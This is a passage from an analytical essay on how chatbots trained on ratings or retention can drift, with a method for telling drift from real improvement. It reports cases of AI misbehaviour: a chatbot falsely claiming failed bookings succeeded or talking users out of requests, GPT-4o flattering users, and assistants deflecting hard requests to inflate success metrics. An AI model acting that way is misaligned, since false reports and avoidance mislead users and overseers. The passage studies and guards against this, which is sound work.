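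Another setting more closely resembles avoiding hard requests. Users asked a chatbot for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. During training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for more information, or to discourage the user from making the trip. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

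The model's behaviour changed in these experiments, but the simulated population of users stayed the same, and nobody could leave. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harmful behaviour. We therefore don't know whether the model would have learned to keep vulnerable users coming back.

It is also unclear how realistic the ratings were. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated users don't represent most people, but argue that the result matters if even a small minority behave this way. That seems reasonable for the therapy setting, where 2% was enough. The argument is less convincing for a setting in which people consider a harmful action, take it and have a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic.

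### Chai's retention experiments

Developers had already been selecting chatbot replies for engagement with real users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot wrote several replies, and a reward model chose which one to send. This changed the replies users received without changing the chatbot's parameters.

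Chai tested three reward models over 30 days, with separate groups of new users. The table compares each with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

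Choosing replies that kept conversations going produced the longest conversations but the smallest rise in retention. A company that selected for conversation length would therefore have chosen a different system from one that selected for retention.

The experiment shows both changed behaviour and, in a limited sense, a changed audience. For every 100 people who would have stayed without the reward model, about 130 stayed with the best one. At least 30 of those 130, or 23%, would have left under the original system. But the extra users may have resembled the others. Irvine and colleagues report average retention, so we can't tell whether the reward model favoured, say, lonely people or those who liked a particular kind of story.

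Chai's experiment also provides limited evidence about repeated selection because it used new users. Each system started with a similar group, so the results don't include any advantage from an audience that earlier versions had shaped. Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations, which would have let earlier audiences influence later versions.

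### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

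The release decision matters here as much as the training. Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and decided to trust the positive results over the testers' doubts.

Return visits were part of those results, according to a New York Times investigation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers produced many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important measure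 for the ChatGPT team.

This ChatGPT update is the clearest known case of a company using return visits to help choose a release and getting model behaviour it didn't want. The A/B test suggests that more people returned, but the case doesn't show a lasting change in ChatGPT's audience. OpenAI began reversing the update within three days, which left little time for people to join or leave because of it.

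The return figures are also averages. ChatGPT's most vocal users disliked the update at once, even though the test had gone well. Perhaps they were a minority whose reaction the average had hidden, or perhaps the flattery became more annoying once people started comparing examples in public. A breakdown by type of user would help distinguish these explanations.

Later events suggest how an existing audience can put pressure on the next release. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and better at recognising distress. Some users complained that it was colder and said they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI now lets customers choose a friendlier personality.

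None of this proves that the earlier versions had attracted people who wanted validation, since those users may have been there all along. But once people are attached to a behaviour, a company that selects releases by daily use will find that behaviour hard to remove.

### Which users carry the most weight?

Studies show that engagement with chatbots differs greatly between users and kinds of conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who had experienced delusional spirals, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. The rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience.

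These are correlations. A user who already feels attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and prompt romantic replies, so the study doesn't show that engagement changed the chatbot's behaviour or its audience. It does suggest that a score based on total messages would give such conversations a lot of weight.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, or heavy use may make people unhappier. Either way, a company that selects for more use would give extra influence to people who are doing badly.

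Other heavy users may have found many uses for a chatbot. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) measured how varied users' early messages were by the average numerical distance between them. An increase of 0.1 in that distance went with 50% to 80% more expected days of use. The study interprets this as an effect of early exploration, but people with more varied needs would probably both explore more and stay longer. Again, this is evidence about which users stay and doesn't show that a model changed its audience.

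Departures can also distort comparisons between light and heavy users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that diversity tended to fall as engagement increased among heavy users of GPT models, but rise among light users. A likely explanation is that people who find the replies repetitive or unhelpful leave early or use the model less. If so, the model's behaviour changed the mix of light and heavy users, but this is an inference from the pattern, since the study didn't follow the people who left.

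The most direct recent experiment comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour after each reply, including whether the user would return within a set number of days. They combined 26 of these predictions into a score and trained the chatbot to prefer replies that scored higher. In a live A/B test, the new version significantly improved long-term retention and positive behaviours such as markers of progress in therapy.

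In simulated conversations, selecting replies for predicted return visits achieved less than half the retention gain of the combined score, because alternative replies hardly differed in their predicted effect on a visit days later. Selecting only for replies that users would agree with achieved 95% of the combined score's gain. A system can therefore increase retention through agreement even if nobody selects replies for return visits.

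The simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress when the researchers selected for agreement and similar signals. Zhu and colleagues interpret the second change as users disclosing less rather than feeling better. This is close to steering, because the same people would keep coming back but bring fewer of their difficult problems, which would make the chatbot's work easier. The researchers designed the combined score to prevent such effects, and in simulation it caused no statistically significant change in expressed distress.

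The live test shows changed behaviour and higher retention, so more people came back than would have otherwise. We can't tell from the higher average whether these extra people were ones Ash was helping, ones who liked its agreement, or both.

### When a different audience is a good result

An audience can change because a product now serves its purpose better. Krueger and colleagues say that auto-induced distributional shift is "not inherently bad", and give the example of a system that warns drivers about imminent collisions. If the system works as intended, drivers avoid the crashes it predicted, and this changes the data it receives.

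A specialised product may do something similar by attracting the people it serves well. *Sports Agent* (2026) compares an early version of a system that answers questions about sports data, from July 2026, with an improved version from October. The share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October, and the share with at least three sessions was 2.26 times as high. Few people would object if the improved version attracted more sports fans and fewer people looking for something else.

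But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better answers from the effects of a different audience or time of year. The sports in season, the number of matches and people's reasons for checking statistics all change between July and October. The figures are consistent with changed behaviour, changed users or both.

Whether a fall in difficult requests is sensible specialisation or a failure also depends on what the service is meant to do. A sports service never promised to help with tax returns, so losing people who want tax advice is harmless. But a company's billing assistant is supposed to handle disputes, and it would be failing if it drove away customers who have them.

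A general-purpose chatbot is harder to judge because its users want incompatible things. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Offering several personalities lets people get different behaviour without leaving, which reduces the pressure to serve one group at another's expense. Offering that choice still leaves open whether the company should give people the behaviour they choose when it may harm them, as in the therapy experiments of Williams and colleagues.

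Retention can be a reasonable goal when people need repeated help. Zhu and colleagues argue that users have to return to a mental-health service to benefit from it, and they cite research in which people who used Ash more saw their symptoms of depression improve more. But people who recover may stop coming, and a release process that counts only return visits would count their recovery as a loss.

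## How can drift be told apart from real improvement?

An operator who knows how hard each request was can use simple arithmetic to separate the effect of better answers from the effect of an easier mix of requests.

### Splitting a rise into its parts

Take a support assistant with these results for the month before training and a month after it:

| | Easy requests | Success on easy | Hard requests | Success on hard | Overall success |
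|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 80% | 500 | 30% | 55.0% |
| After | 700 | 78% | 200 | 28% | 66.9% |

Overall success rises by 11.9 points, although the assistant does worse on both kinds of request. Applying the old success rates to the new requests isolates the effect of the changed mix. The old assistant would have averaged $(700 \times 0.80 + 200 \times 0.30)/900 = 68.9\%$ on them, so the easier mix adds 13.9 points. The actual average is 66.9%, so worse performance takes away 2 points.

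If $w_g$ is the share of requests in group $g$, $s_g$ is the success rate for that group, and a prime marks the later month, the split is

$$\bar s' - \bar s = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,s_g + \sum_g w'_g\,(s'_g - s_g)$$

With this many requests, chance alone could move the performance term by about 4 points either way, so the assistant may not really have got worse. But better answers almost certainly don't explain the rise.

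The choice of mix matters when the groups change by different amounts. If success had risen to 82% on easy requests and fallen to 20% on hard ones, the performance term would be −0.7 points with the new mix and −4 with the old one. The old mix is better for judging whether the original users would get better service, because the new mix gives little weight to those who have left.

The split doesn't explain why the mix changed. The company may have made its bills clearer, so fewer people had anything to dispute. Broad categories can also hide drift. If half the hard requests concern a single wrong charge (50% success) and half concern contract terms (10%), the group averages 30%. When the people with contract questions leave, success on hard requests rises to 50%, and the split wrongly counts the gain as better performance.

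### Why the label has to come before the reply

A difficulty label should describe the request as it arrived, because the assistant's reply can change how the conversation looks. Suppose the assistant starts with the "before" results above, then learns to steer 100 of the 500 billing disputes toward downloading an invoice, and 80 of those conversations close. An analyst who labels whole conversations would see 600 easy requests with 80% success and 400 disputes with 30%. Overall success would rise to 60%, apparently because people were asking easier questions.

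If the operator labels the opening message, all 500 disputes stay in the hard group. But if closure still counts as success, 200 of them now succeed, and the assistant seems to have improved from 30% to 40%. The loss appears only if the operator also judges success against the original problem, which the assistant settled in 120 of the 500 cases, or 24%.

The model's own success rate is a poor substitute for a difficulty label. Chakma and colleagues repeatedly measured success rates and compared which problems each measurement identified as hard. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the lists of hard problems had an overlap of only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means they are identical. The researchers projected that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem, but a live request usually gets one.

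Difficulty labels based on a single outcome can make an unchanged model appear to improve. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 requests, it will fail about 70 of them. If the operator labels those 70 "hard" and runs the same model on them again, it will solve about 21, so its success rate on "hard" requests will appear to have risen from 0% to 30%.

A safer method is to build a classifier from old data, using only the opening message and the account record, and to freeze it before training starts. It will gradually go out of date, so it needs a category for requests it doesn't recognise.

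### What each measure catches and misses

Dividing successes by all requests received, rather than by those the assistant attempted, keeps deflected cases in the count. Intercom publishes such a measure, called the automation rate, for its support agent, Fin. It multiplies the involvement rate, which is the share of all conversations in which Fin took part, by the resolution rate, which is the share of those conversations that Fin resolved.

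The automation rate, which is the involvement rate multiplied by the resolution rate, is harder to distort than the resolution rate alone. Intercom used to count Fin as involved even in conversations it had no chance to answer, but no longer does. Suppose that, out of 1,000 conversations, the old definition counts Fin as involved in 800, of which it resolves 420 and has no chance to answer 100. Under the new definition, the resolution rate rises from 52.5% to 60% and the involvement rate falls from 80% to 70%, but the automation rate stays at 42%.

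This measure still leaves out requests that never reach the system. Intercom notes that if it can't see a company's full support volume, the involvement rate can be 100%, which makes the automation rate equal the resolution rate. Success per request received also rises when people with hard problems stop writing, as in the first example, where every request counted.

Breaking the attempt rate down by difficulty shows avoidance more directly. Cursor's engineers caught Composer asking unnecessary questions by watching its overall editing rate, but an overall rate can stay level while the model changes which requests it attempts. If attempts rise from 90% to 100% on easy requests and fall from 70% to 60% on equally common hard ones, the overall rate stays at 80%. The breakdown doesn't distinguish avoidance from a justified handoff, and a perfunctory answer still counts as an attempt.

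Replaying a fixed set of saved requests through the old and new versions of the model removes any difference in who is asking. Running the set twice, once with the model free to deflect and once with instructions to attempt every request, helps distinguish avoidance from forgetting. If the new version attempts fewer hard requests when free to deflect but does as well as the old one when told to try, it has learned avoidance. If it does worse even when told to try, forgetting is more likely. Replay works best for opening messages, because later user messages in a saved conversation respond to what the old model wrote. It also can't show whether users would come back.

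Counting customers who get in touch again helps identify tickets that closed without a solution. Osmundsen, an Intercom customer, asked the company to count anyone who opens a new conversation within a chosen period, as well as anyone who reopens the old one. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), Osmundsen notes that even a customer who confirms a solution may later find that it didn't work. Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026. Customers can also return by phone or email, so the count should include those contacts too.

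Hospitals have a similar problem, because they can improve their records by transferring dying patients elsewhere. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) therefore recommends counting every death within 30 days, whatever the cause and wherever it happens. For a support service, counting recontact through any channel still misses customers who give up and wrongly includes those who return with a new problem. Asking a random sample of silent customers whether their problem was solved would help with both, though not all would answer.

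Retention by cohort can show whether the service is losing particular users. The operator groups people by the month and difficulty of their first request, then tracks what share of each original group is still active after one, three and six months. The method is slow, and low retention doesn't always mean the service failed, since someone who has recovered a password may have no reason to return. The operator therefore compares each group with similar newcomers who used the old version. Cohorts also leave out people who never tried the service because they had heard it was useless.

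### What a randomised test leaves out

Random assignment makes two groups comparable, but only among the people and requests that enter the test. This limit mattered when METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied whether AI tools make programmers faster (METR, 2026). The experiment began in August 2025, and 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI.

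Between 30% and 50% of the developers in METR's study said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One held back tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers refused to take part at all. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers from an earlier study and 4% less for new recruits, but both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. One remedy it lists is to give developers fixed tasks, which resembles replaying saved requests.

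A test of a live assistant can also miss the people who use it least. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test includes about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily visitors. Someone who visits on a share $p$ of days has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of appearing in a $k$-day test. A person who needs support once a month has only about a 21% chance of appearing in a one-week test.

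Wang and colleagues propose a correction that repeats the analysis with each day left out in turn, then uses the change in the result to estimate what a much longer test would find. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the correction reduced the average error from 0.022 to about −0.002. But the method assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit. Drift may break that assumption, so the operator should first check whether the two groups were active on the same number of days.

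Even a test that includes every current user can't show who will arrive later. If the assistant's bad reputation cuts the number of newcomers with disputes from 100 a month to 50, random assignment sends about 25 to each version. The two groups look the same, although the new version may have caused the drop. Users may also leave only after the test ends, since a customer with an annual contract can't easily leave during a two-week test. Ma's recommender example, in which a successful test precedes a long-run decline, depends on the same delay.

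### What happened when states scored heart surgeons

The best-studied human parallel comes from coronary bypass surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for the operation in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases wouldn't look worse.

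*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether surgeons began to choose healthier patients. It used Medicare records for elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 and compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes national trends, but it assumes that the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest.

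They studied two overlapping groups. One was everyone who had bypass surgery, which is usually planned, so a surgeon can decline a patient. The other was everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, an emergency in which hospitals have little choice about whom to admit. They measured how ill each patient had been by the patient's hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year.

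| Change relative to other states | Bypass patients | All heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier illness | Fell by 3.7% to 5.3% | Didn't fall |
| Deaths within a year | Fell by about 1 point | Didn't fall; possibly rose by 0.45 points |

Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths after surgery to healthier patients, though anyone who looked only at operations would have concluded that surgery had become safer. Their evidence on how ill the patients were supports this explanation better than their comparison of deaths does. Only about 16% of elderly heart attack patients had bypass surgery in 1994, so even if better surgery had cut the death rate among those patients by 1 percentage point, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only about 0.16 points, too little for the study to detect.

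There were also signs of harm. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points. These patients also had fewer angioplasties, an alternative to bypass surgery for blocked arteries, while the increase in bypass surgery went to healthier patients. Some of the change in which hospitals treated which patients may have been useful, because teaching hospitals treated a larger share of the sickest people. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, overall, the scores harmed patients in the short run.

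### Why adjusting for difficulty didn't remove the incentive

A surgeon can examine patients, but the analyst who adjusts the surgeon's score for risk has only their records. Suppose the analyst predicts a 4% chance of death for each of 100 patients, but the surgeon can tell that half have a 2% chance and half have a 6% chance. If the surgeon operates on everyone, the expected number of deaths is four, as the analyst predicts. If the surgeon operates only on the healthier half, the expected number is one, but the analyst predicts two, so the surgeon looks twice as good without operating any better.

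Let $Y$ be the outcome, $x$ the recorded facts and $z$ what only the surgeon notices. Accepting a patient changes the adjusted score on average by

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x,z] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]$$

This averages to zero over all patients with the same record, but not over the ones a surgeon chooses. Adjustment therefore removes the reward for selecting on $x$ but not for selecting on $z$.

Surgeons seem to use information that formal scores lack. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* reports that one heart unit turned down 12.8% of the patients referred to it. Surgeons considered about two-thirds of those patients too risky, yet many of those turned down had low scores on a standard risk scale. This evidence comes from a single unit and doesn't show that published scores influenced the decisions.

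Dranove and colleagues give two further reasons a surgeon might avoid sick patients, even if the surgeon knows no more than the analyst. Weak and strong surgeons may have more similar results when patients are fairly healthy, so an easy caseload hides a surgeon's weakness. A run of bad luck can ruin a reputation, so a cautious surgeon may avoid patients whose outcomes are least predictable.

If the operator adjusts rewards using a broad label, a language model, like a surgeon, can have information about a case that the adjustment leaves out. Suppose the operator expects 30% success on every dispute, but the model can detect from the message that a contract question has only a 10% chance. Attempting it then scores 20 points below expectation on average. As with a batch-wide baseline, training then favours deflecting if deflections are left out of the score, but not if they count as failures.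 Whether declined cases are counted matters more here than the adjustment, and bypass scores left out the patients whom surgeons declined.

### How strong is the surgical evidence?

Researchers still disagree about how much selection took place. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey by Schneider and Epstein in which 63% of heart surgeons said they had become more selective. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* cites an analysis suggesting that New York's risk adjustment protected surgeons who took risky patients, but concludes that surgeons became more selective anyway. Fear of a bad score may be enough to make surgeons avoid risky patients, even if the adjustment is fair.

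The main counter-evidence comes from *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004), which compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first identified a hospital as having high mortality, the hospital performed about five fewer bypass operations a month, a fall of roughly 10%. The decline was mostly in low-risk patients, and the number of high-risk patients didn't fall. Risk-adjusted mortality dropped by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% before the hospital was identified.

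These results are evidence against the idea that badly rated hospitals improved their scores by turning away patients with high recorded risk. The hospitals could still have turned away patients who looked sicker than their records showed. Cutler and colleagues also compared hospitals with each other, so they would not have detected a change if every hospital in the state had started avoiding hard cases. The comparison between states could detect that.

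Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Health Care Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients*, examined a period when Pennsylvania's surgeons knew the state would score them but patients couldn't yet see the results. The death rate among bypass patients fell by only 0.05 points, which Chen and Meinecke interpret as evidence of neither selection nor better surgery. Surgeons may have reacted more strongly once their scores became public.

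A wider review, *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016), is more favourable to published scores. It found mostly positive effects across 27 studies, and pooling ten of them gave an estimated 15% lower risk of death. But 14 of the studies compared the same facilities before and after publication, which makes it hard to rule out general medical progress or a change in patients. The review also includes a comparison of angioplasty patients by Moscucci and colleagues. In-hospital deaths were 0.83% in New York, which published results, and 1.54% in Michigan, which didn't, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for patients' other illnesses.

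There is fairly strong evidence that some surgeons avoided risky patients, but weaker evidence that this outweighed the benefits of publication. Dranove and colleagues studied at most the first four years of publication, and they warn that the long-run benefits could be large. They suggest scoring the care of everyone with an illness, not only those who have an operation.

Some states tried a different remedy, removing patients in cardiogenic shock, a life-threatening failure of the heart, from the published death rates. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) link this rule to less avoidance in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*. The patient is in shock before the surgeon decides anything, so the surgeon can't create the reason for the exclusion, as Composer could with its broken commands.

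### A test plan

A team that trains on live outcomes could prepare four things before it starts:

1. Freeze a difficulty classifier that uses only the opening message and the account record.
2. Save a random sample of requests at each level of difficulty and keep it out of training. Reviewers who don't know which version wrote a reply should judge whether it settles the original problem or passes the user to someone who can.
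3. Randomly assign newcomers, at first contact, to the old version or the continually trained one, and keep them there for at least six months.
4. If possible, randomly choose some regions or client businesses to receive only the trained version and others to receive only the old one, so that a difference in reputation can affect who arrives.

The team should also write down how it will interpret the results before it sees them.

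| Measure | Result that would indicate drift | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Live success and replay | Live success rises, but replay success at the original mix doesn't | Both rise, including on hard requests |
| Attempts at hard requests | They fall, and the old version solved many of the requests that the new one deflects | They hold steady, or fall only where a handoff works better |
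| Recontact through any channel | More hard tickets close, but more of those customers write or call again | More hard tickets close and fewer customers return with the same problem |
| Retention from first visit | Newcomers with hard first requests leave sooner than under the old version | They stay at least as long |
| New arrivals | The number with hard requests falls only where the trained version runs | It changes equally everywhere |

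Finding no drift is reassuring only if the sample includes enough hard requests. If two versions are tested on separate samples of 500 hard requests and each succeeds on about 30%, a difference of up to about 6 points between them could easily be chance. With 2,000 requests in each sample, the margin is about 3 points. Running the same requests through both versions usually narrows the margin further.
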